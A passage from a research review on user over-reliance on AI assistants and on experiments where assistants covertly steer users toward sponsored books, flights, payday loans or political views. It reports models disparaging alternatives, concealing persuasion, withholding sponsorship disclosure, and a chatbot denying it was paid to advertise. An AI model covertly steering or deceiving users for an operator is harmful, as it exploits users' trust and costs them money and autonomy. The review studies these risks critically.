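Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged some new items on their own.

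With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both measurements were taken after people had used the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

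People therefore seem to have recovered somewhat between sessions. The larger fall may reflect tiredness, or less effort right after the chatbot had done the work. No group did the same task for four weeks without AI, so the researchers can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen anyway. The fall came almost entirely from people mistaking fake items for real ones, which fits the idea that they had become less suspicious.

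This study measures skill more directly than checking. A person can get worse at spotting fake pictures and still look up every headline. The researchers had also removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants had hardly any errors to catch and agreeing with it was a good policy.

The closest thing to a measure of checking is a count of phrases that participants typed to the chatbot. The score for agreement, based on phrases like "that makes sense", rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. The score for questioning, based on phrases like "how do you know", didn't fall. It was 12.8% in the first session and 15.6% in the last.

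Rani and colleagues also compared what each participant wrote about the chatbot at the beginning and end. They concluded that 14 people, or 21%, had moved from relying on themselves towards passively accepting its guidance. Another 8 had become more sceptical, and 15 had stayed self-reliant. These labels depend heavily on interpretation. The paper quotes one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

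### Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

The closest thing to a direct test of habituation is a study of programmers. Many software projects now receive code from AI agents, and human reviewers approve each proposed change, comment on it or send it back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten such changes on the code-sharing site GitHub during about seven months in 2025.

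The average reviewer approved 30.5% of the AI agents' changes in the earlier period and 36.6% in the later one. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

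Yu and colleagues think this pattern fits habituation better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were good would approve more code but still inspect it as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so someone who inspects better code just as closely will write fewer comments.

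The agents received updates during 2025, so their code may well have got better, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against this explanation, but for any one reviewer the two rise together and are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have become busier. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because code spent longer in a queue.

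People face a similar task when an agent asks for permission to act on their behalf. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Data from Anthropic, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), only partly fit this account, because experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often.

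Experienced users may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That could work well for a coding agent whose mistakes crash a program. It would work badly for a shopping assistant that steers its user, because a slightly overpriced hotel looks much like a good one. The difference between new and experienced users may also partly reflect which people keep using agents.

### How trust carries over

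Repeated use could also make people rely on an assistant more by increasing their trust in it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to answer 30 questions in a row with a simulated AI. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The more people trusted the AI after one question, the more likely they were to switch to its answer on the next question if they had initially disagreed. Doctors diagnosing invented patients accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Too little trust also led to mistakes, as doctors rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

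Trust correlated very strongly with adopting the AI's answer (0.80 to 0.95), but Srinivasan and Thomason calculated the correlations after grouping answers by level of trust, which averages out most of the variation between individual decisions. Part of the relationship may also come from people who trusted and followed the AI throughout, with no change over time.

Participants also found out after every question whether the AI had been right, so bad advice could quickly reduce their trust. A shopper who never learns about the better kettle has no reason to trust the assistant less. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust in the AI from their behaviour alone, but the estimates were inaccurate. If providers have the same difficulty, they can't easily time a warning, or an attempt to steer, for when a user is most trusting.

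Trust can also carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI to correct grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. For every 10 points higher people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. People with higher estimates also let the AI answer for them more often.

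Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. People who learn this slowly would need to see more good answers than the checking model predicts before they stopped checking, and more bad ones before they started again.

The carry-over could help a provider that wanted to steer users. Few conversations involve buying advice, so an assistant could answer everything else honestly and earn trust that partly extends to shopping. But the experiment covered only 30 choices per person, so it doesn't show whether trust built over a year of good recipes would carry over more or less strongly.

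### Six months on a German campus

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Respondents' average rating of its reliability on an eight-point scale was 4.1 in the first survey, 5.0 in the second and 4.9 in the third.

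The share of participants who felt able to check the correctness of solutions to difficult problems was 85.7% in the first survey, 91.4% in the second and 68.1% in the third. The drop is hard to interpret because the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined. The first and last percentages correspond to about 18 of 21 people and 15 of 22. The question also measured people's confidence that they could check, not how often they did.

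Other answers suggest that people kept using sources besides ChatGPT. The share who usually thought about a hard problem, searched the internet and then asked ChatGPT rose from 14% to 39%. Because they searched before asking ChatGPT, they may have been gathering information rather than checking its answer. The share who asked ChatGPT first and then searched the internet, which looks more like checking, rose from zero to 13%, or three people.

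### The case that checking is a routine

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) disputes the assumption that people check less as they trust more. In much of the older research on automation, people had to accept or reject a single recommendation, often with no practical way to verify it first. Chatbot users can ask again, request the reasoning or look something up in seconds. Pyae argues that checking a chatbot's answers can become a routine like proofreading, which careful writers do even when they think the text is fine.

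In Pyae's survey of 153 chatbot users, 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 36.6% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Some participants described both attitudes, including one who usually trusted the chatbot but wrote, "i always check the response". When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content and 52% chose numbers, while 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

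If Pyae is right, people's checking never depended on doubt, so years of good answers won't necessarily make them careless. Checking could even become more routine with practice. This is a serious alternative to habituation, but the survey can't establish it.

Participants came from technology-oriented online communities. About 70% were students, and three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. Several mentioned mistakes in mathematics, which people with that background are well placed to notice. People who use an assistant mainly for shopping and health questions may have had fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

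The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and the noise in single-question measures tends to hide real relationships. After Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every item, the correlation between trust and checking was −0.12, and the data were compatible with anything from −0.28 to 0.04. This rules out a strong tendency for trusting people to check less, but not a weak one. People may also exaggerate how often they check, since it sounds responsible.

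In the one-session experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people's existing trust in chatbots affected whether they checked. Pyae also surveyed everyone only once, so the survey could have missed a decline in checking. A person who used to check nine answers in ten and now checks five in ten could still truthfully agree that they double-check.

Checking an assistant's facts might not expose steering, since everything it says about the hotel it recommends can be true even if a better one exists.

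### How often people open a source

Records of what people click don't rely on people's own reports, which can be exaggerated. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

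In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants rarely examined the references in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Satisfaction was high on most systems, and participants often accepted answers without looking at the references, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

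A low click rate could mean that people are satisfied, that they don't care much or that they trust the answer blindly, and the click record looks the same in each case. Someone who asks when a museum closes may get everything they need from one sentence. Someone else may doubt a claim about a celebrity but not care enough to look it up. A third person may accept advice about a medicine because the assistant has always seemed right.

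Researchers could begin to tell these cases apart by varying the stakes and whether the answer is right. Indifferent people should click more when a mistake would cost them money, while those who trust blindly would not. Visiting fewer sites isn't always harmful. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people choosing between options with ChatGPT opened fewer external websites than people using Google, but did no worse.

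Satisfaction ratings can't establish whether people check an assistant's answers less with repeated use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on real conversations with Claude in which people's beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet they rated the conversations favourably.

Opening more of the cited sources would also give users only limited protection, because the assistant chooses which sources to cite. Users can learn whether those sources support the answer, but not what the answer left out. To find a better hotel that the assistant omitted, they have to search independently or ask a second assistant. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' study asked a second AI system, but that is little evidence of how often people compare assistants when they shop.

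Follow-up questions are a similarly ambiguous sign of checking. Three quarters of Pyae's participants said they often ask a chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer, but someone can do that without doubting anything in it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites an experiment in which most people relied on a single prompt.

Surveys of stated trust are no better a guide to behaviour. Nearly half of Pyae's participants chose the midpoint when asked whether they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and a person who chose it might check every answer or none.

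### The missing study

The evidence that repeated use makes people check less is suggestive but weak. None of these studies recorded the checks themselves over a long period while holding accuracy fixed:

| Study | Duration | Same people throughout | What it measured | Accuracy held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes | Unaided skill and phrases typed to the chatbot | Yes |
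| Yu and colleagues | About seven months | Yes | Approvals and comments | No |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 30 questions | Yes | Trust and adopting advice | Yes |
| Biswas and colleagues | 30 choices | Yes | Beliefs and letting the AI answer | Yes, within each task |
| Hümmer and colleagues | About six months | No | Confidence in being able to check | No |
| Pyae | One survey | Not applicable | Stated trust and checking | No |

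De Jong makes a similar complaint about research on AI-assisted decisions, most of which tests people in a single session. One exception is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its flaws. This suggests that trust can grow without perfect performance, but it doesn't show that the experts checked less.

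A better study could give 300 people an assistant whose underlying model stays the same for three months. The researchers would randomly assign half to use it daily and the rest to use it weekly. A browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used would record whether people opened a source, searched for alternatives or asked another assistant.

The researchers would also make one answer in 50 slightly worse, for instance recommending a kettle that costs $5 more than an identical one, and refund the difference afterwards. Someone in the daily group who asked ten questions a day would see about 18 such answers in three months. If habituation is real, the daily users should check less over time and catch fewer of these answers, while the weekly users should change more slowly.

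In a final phase, the researchers could show half of each group some obvious mistakes and see who starts checking again. They should avoid reminding people to check during the study, because that would change the behaviour they want to measure. De Jong warns that people may also get used to such reminders and dismiss them, so a "please verify" notice on every answer might work in the first week but not in the tenth.

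## Experiments in which an assistant steers on purpose

Several research teams have tested whether a persuasive assistant can change what people choose the first time they use it, by giving the assistant hidden instructions to favour a product or an opinion. If it can, a provider that wanted to steer its users would not have to wait for them to form a habit.

### Choosing a free e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards. One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked with an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B.

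Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it got the five books that best matched the request, and the software picked one of the five at random as "sponsored". On the search page, two of every ten books were sponsored. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each of the five groups had about 400 people:

| Group | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
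|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | At the top of each page of results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the assistant's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | First in the list, by an assistant told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
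| Concealed persuasion | By an assistant told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Compared with the 20% expected by chance, open persuasion changed the choices of about 41 in every 100 people, concealed persuasion about 21, and placement in the chat about 7. The search page's result of 22.4% could be due to chance.

All five models persuaded people when told to. In the persuasion group, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each figure comes from only about 80 people, so the differences between models could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show whether any model would favour a sponsor without being told to.

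### Wording mattered more than order

Putting the sponsored book at the front of the assistant's list added only about 7 percentage points, while persuasive wording added another 34. This suggests that people don't simply take whatever comes first, which somewhat weakens the argument about first answers.

The effect of order looks less unusual next to the experiments on ranked lists. In the chat, the sponsored book got 34% more choices than its fair share, compared with 53% more clicks for the top article in Sowiport's shuffled lists. Choosing a book to keep is also more like booking a hotel than clicking on one, and Ursu found that a hotel's position didn't affect bookings once people had opened its page.

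The design may have kept the effect of order small. People could swipe through a row of only five books, so the last took hardly more effort to reach than the first, whereas reaching the twentieth hotel on a travel site takes a lot of scrolling. Regular readers also know what they like and can tell from a neutral description whether a book is a romance or a war novel. Someone comparing travel insurance has less to judge by and might rely more on the order.

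The assistant in the placement group also gave no opinion about which book was best, whereas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually gives one when it recommends a product. A reply that names one phone as "my pick" combines first place with persuasive wording. To test the effect of the first answer by itself, researchers would need a group whose assistant names only one book and describes it neutrally. Until someone does this, the best reading of the results is that people follow an assistant's descriptions of the options much more than the order in which it lists them.

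The experiment can't measure the effect of habit, because each person took part in only one session of about 11 minutes. Three quarters of the participants already used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, but they had no history with this one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that repeated use could strengthen the effect as people come to trust the assistant, or weaken it as they grow sceptical. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses browsing and conversation records from outside the laboratory and finds that assistants can move people towards brands they hadn't engaged with before, though the assistants' mentions of brands weren't randomly assigned.

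### Running down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' persuasive tactics into eleven types and compared how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books. In the openly persuasive conversations, exaggerated praise was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and links to the person's stated tastes were 65 points more common. Demonstrably false claims in a book's favour were only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

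They treated the other books much worse. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Criticizing the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did. People whose assistant raised doubts about every book except the sponsored one were about 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book than people whose assistant spread its doubts evenly. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the person's tastes. Praise had no clear relationship with choices.

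Praise may still have helped. Nearly every persuasive conversation contained it, so there were hardly any without it for comparison. The researchers also didn't assign the tactics at random. The assistant might have given more warnings about the other books to readers who seemed unsure, and those readers might have been easier to persuade anyway.

Still, the finding makes it harder to recommend fact-checking as a defence. If an assistant warns that a novel has a slow middle section, the warning may well be true, and a user who checks will find reviews that agree. The assistant has misled the user by leaving out that the sponsored novel it praised is just as slow. To notice this, the user would have to look for faults in the sponsored novel too.

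Models told to hide their intent mostly stopped using the flat descriptions, used fewer warnings and personal appeals, and persuaded fewer people as a result. The measured differences in tactics and language statistically account for more than 90% of the gap between open and concealed persuasion, so a provider that wants to avoid notice seems to lose some influence by doing so.

### Who noticed

After choosing, participants were asked directly whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. A group could therefore score low because few people suspected anything or because those who did named the wrong books.

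Most people in the persuasion groups suspected nothing. Under open persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. In the placement groups, about 11% reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books much less accurately. Some people apparently suspect any shopping site of bias. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is not clearly higher than the rate in the placement groups, even though the assistant had changed about a fifth of the group's choices.

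These figures are better evidence that people miss steering than those from Epstein and Robertson's search experiments, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants directly about bias. Shoppers at home aren't asked, so an even smaller share of them may notice.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied ads in a wider range of tasks. They had 179 people use a chatbot for things like planning meals or drafting a cover letter, in sessions of about half an hour, including questionnaires. For two thirds of them, the system guessed their interests from the conversation, chose a suitable product and had the model work it into the reply. Half of the people who got ads also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained one.

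Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of the people who got ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant wrote, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Others saw names such as Coursera and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular.

People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it more helpful and credible than did people who used it without ads. Some of them had mistaken the advertisers' links for sources. According to *Ads That Talk Back*, a presentation of the published version of the study, this group also viewed products more favourably than any other group did. The older GPT-3.5 handled the ads more clumsily, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson".

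The study had only about 30 people in each of its six groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It also put ads into every reply where the product was remotely relevant, which probably made them easier to notice than occasional ads would have been. It measured people's opinions of the chatbot but did not measure their purchases.

But the ratings suggest that user satisfaction is a poor warning sign. People rated GPT-4o's replies higher when they contained ads, but when Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a smaller model's replies, it scored the version with ads lower in every category. When asked about advertising, many participants who had not recognised the ads in their own conversations described ads inside a chatbot's replies as manipulative or intrusive.

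### What a "Sponsored" label changes

Salvi and colleagues expected labelling to protect people from steering. Participants in the labelled group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and then saw "Sponsored" next to each promoted product. They chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often than people without the label, but this difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers had run the unlabelled version a few weeks earlier in a separate study, so the two groups may have differed slightly in other ways.

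The experiment makes it unlikely that labels remove most of the effect of persuasion, but they could still be of some use, since a fall of 15 points would remove more than a third of it. In Epstein and colleagues' search experiments, by contrast, a banner and a mark on each result cut the shift in votes by about two thirds. Readers in those experiments could open another page written by someone else, whereas in the chat the only descriptions of the other books came from the assistant that was disparaging them.

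The label also marked only the sponsored book, but the warnings and dull descriptions that best predicted people's choices were in the text about the other four. Someone who discounted everything the assistant wrote about the sponsored book could still have been discouraged from choosing the others.

Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, even though they had been told about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. Some may also have thought that a disclosed promotion didn't count as bias. In a few conversations, the assistant presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

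In Tang and colleagues' study, about half of the 58 people with a "Sponsored" link noticed it, so the label could not inform the rest. No more than four people clicked the link. About 18 instead asked the chatbot about the ads, and when one of them asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it denied this. People with the label gave GPT-4o lower ratings than those who got unlabelled ads, which suggests that disclosure affected some of them and gives companies a reason to make labels easy to miss.

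Labels also change where people want an ad to be. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 conversations and added the same ad to each reply in four different places. People then compared the versions in pairs, giving 18,576 judgements in all. The researchers turned the overall preferences into scores that add up to 1, so a place that people neither liked nor disliked would score 0.25:

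| Place of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People disliked ads at the start of an answer, whether or not the ads were labelled. They preferred unlabelled ads inside the answer, where an ad reads most like advice, and labelled ads at the end. A company that adjusted unlabelled ads to please its users could therefore end up blending them into the text without intending to deceive anyone. But people were comparing versions shown together, and their preferences don't show whether they would follow the advice.

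ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear after the answer, which is the arrangement people liked best. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the assistant itself argued for the product. The weak effect of the label in that experiment is therefore little evidence about a separate ad below an independent answer. It is more relevant to formats that let a sponsor's message into the conversation, such as OpenAI's Sponsored Agents or Google's AI explainers.

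### Steering opinions

An assistant can steer users' opinions without presenting an argument as its own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two groups had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good when helping one group and that it is bad when helping the other. A third group wrote without help.

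People were about twice as likely to argue for the side their assistant favoured as people without an assistant were. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is usually considered small.

Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly moved further towards the assistant's side. But those who took four to six minutes also moved towards it, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

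The comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment can't show how a balanced one would have affected people. A newer study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, supports the main result with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of the bias. People who read the same suggestions as ordinary text were influenced less, which suggests that people are partly persuaded by what they write. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

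In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Both groups moved against their own party's usual priorities, although people change a made-up budget more easily than they change their vote.

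The other task concerned obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Here too, people often moved towards the model's side. But on the topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. An answer can therefore shift opinions without anyone intending it to, so it is hard to choose a neutral answer to measure steering against.

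People who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Neither comparison was randomised, so knowledge of AI may not explain the difference.

Most of these experiments strongly instructed models to take one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also tests models with only their usual leanings and reports that language models influence political attitudes. It points out that a model can be liberal on average but conservative on a particular topic, so its overall score may not predict which way a conversation will push someone.

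### If people keep what they were steered to

One could argue from Salvi and colleagues' results that the persuasive bookseller harmed nobody. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Under open persuasion, 37.6% kept it, compared with 30.3% under chat placement and 33.1% on the search page. The differences could be chance, but they give no sign that people valued their books less after persuasion. They were also about as confident as the other groups that the book suited them.

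The steering may have done shoppers very little harm. The sponsored books came at random from the five best matches to each request, so on average they were as suitable as the others. De Cornière and Taylor's model predicts little harm from moving people between good matches when they are close to indifferent.

But the test only shows whether someone valued the book at more than $1. Suppose a reader would have valued their own choice at $4 and values the sponsored one at $2. They would keep either book over the dollar, so the test would miss the $2 they lost. Most participants took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that many didn't care much about their choice. People may be harder to steer when they care more about what they choose.

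Participants also hadn't read the books yet, so their opinions came largely from the assistant's descriptions. Successful persuasion would therefore raise the value they placed on a book whether or not they later enjoyed it. A better test would measure that value again after they had finished reading.

After revealing which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, Salvi and colleagues asked participants again whether they wanted to keep their book or take the dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points under chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. In the open persuasion group, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book, or roughly one in six, now took the dollar.

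Some of the 26 may have been annoyed at the deception but thought the book was fine. The other five sixths stood by their choice, which supports the defender's view, though they still didn't know which book they would have picked without the persuasion.

Salvi and colleagues also didn't test whether an assistant can steer people to more expensive products, which is the most obvious way for users to lose money. Participants didn't pay for their books, and the software chose the sponsored ones without regard to price. A real seller has most reason to pay for recommendations of products with high margins. If an assistant can move 41 people in 100 to a book that is no better for them, it might also move many of them to one that costs $3 more, though a visible difference in price might make people more careful.

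## Tests of models whose operator and user want different things

A booking site that takes a share of each ticket price earns more from a $1,350 flight than from a $600 one, but the traveller would rather pay less. In tests without human participants, researchers have examined how language models handle conflicts like this. They give the model instructions from an imaginary operator (the company that deploys the model) and a request from an imaginary user, then count how often the reply serves the operator at the user's expense.

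### The sponsored flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on seven conflicts between operator and user. In the first, the model was the assistant on a flight booking site, with instructions to favour three sponsoring airlines. The wording was mild, for example "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". When a user asked to fly to Mumbai, the model had to suggest one of two similar flights from New York, a sponsored one that cost $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one that cost $500 to $699. The researchers picked the airlines at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning (on or off).

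In the April 2026 version of the paper, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The results depended heavily on whether a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In a follow-up with similar flights, GPT-5.1's baseline rate of recommending the sponsored flight was 33% with reasoning and 93% without. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight after reasoning, so its 28% in the main test probably comes mostly from immediate answers. The prompt for immediate answers also told the models to add nothing else, so they couldn't mention the cheaper flight, which a real assistant would usually have room to do.

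Rewording the operator's instruction made no clear difference. Adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's interest led many models to recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Because most models responded to such instructions, Wu and colleagues argue that the websites that deploy chatbots should be responsible for how the chatbots behave, along with the companies that train the models.

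### Richer users and more expensive flights

Each request included a detail about the user. Some users were neurosurgeons or partners at a consulting firm, while others worked in a warehouse or a fast food restaurant. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often to the poorer users. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended it to them more than half of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never did. Reasoning widened the gap, on average raising the rate for wealthier users by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer users by 9 points, though the second change could be due to chance.

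The reasons for the trips differed too. Wealthier users were travelling for a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while poorer ones had a pressing problem, such as a relative who needed care. The models may have been reacting partly to the purpose of the trip.

The neurosurgeon gets nothing for the extra $700, though one could call the choice considerate because spending that much hurts a neurosurgeon less than a warehouse worker.

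The follow-up experiment stated the user's wealth and the site's commission outright. Wu and colleagues described the results with this formula, after putting the last two terms on a common scale:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c − s) ÷ w + γ × r × s

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The baseline α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. The higher β is, the more the cost to the user affects the recommendation, and γ does the same for the site's earnings. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the difference is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but 0.7% of the wealth of someone with $100,000. A model with a high β should therefore recommend it much less often to the first person.

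Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission, even though it ranged from 1% to 20% of the ticket price ($13.50 to $270 on a $1,350 ticket). In Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, an adviser becomes more biased as the gap between commissions grows. A language model doesn't receive the commission, and many of these models seem to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors regardless of how much the site earned. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase how often they did so.

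Models still recommended the sponsored flight in 21% of trials on average when users could afford only the cheaper one, and in 32% when users could afford neither.

### What the replies left out

In the second experiment, the user had already picked the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Wu and colleagues measured how often replies mentioned the sponsored flight anyway and examined how they did so. The table covers replies written after reasoning and gives the rate for poorer users first, then wealthier users. The last two columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

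| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100%, 100% | 93%, 97% | 38%, 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94%, 93% | 18%, 43% | 84%, 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66%, 93% | 3%, 34% | 74%, 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56%, 69% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives lower figures in the first column, 28% and 50%.

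Wu and colleagues found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers in any reply. Across all models, 21% of replies left out the sponsored flight's price, and older models such as GPT-3.5 did so most often. But 65% didn't disclose the sponsorship, which the researchers say could break American rules on deceptive advertising. Checking the facts in such a reply wouldn't reveal why it mentioned a flight that cost twice as much.

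Claude 4.5 Opus had the worst disclosure rate of the four models, but it never described the sponsored flight as better, so its users had little reason to switch. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship most often but also promoted the flight most strongly. The operator's instructions didn't mention disclosure, so adding a sentence that requires it might change these rates considerably.

The disclosure figures also depend on how researchers grade the replies. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI, again using another language model as the grader. At first, only 3% of replies seemed to hide the sponsorship, because the grader was also reading the models' reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the instructions. After Maier and colleagues removed the reasoning,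 the average was 72% for the open-weight models.

### Homework help and payday loans

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote certain companies when this was necessary for the user's benefit. One user wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were paid study services. All ten models tried to solve the problem every time, so none held back an answer to send the user elsewhere. However, Claude 4.5 Opus also promoted a sponsor in 25% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

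Another user was short of money for needs such as rent or a brother's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders in at most 1% of replies. Each of the other nine models did so in at least 60%, although the instruction allowed promotion only for the user's benefit.

Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 of their replies, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8%. But these figures count any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase like "payday loan", including replies that advised against one. They read 30 random replies and concluded that fewer than 2% were miscounted, but the sample is too small to support that estimate. Even if none of the 30 were miscounted, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

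### Do newer models treat users better?

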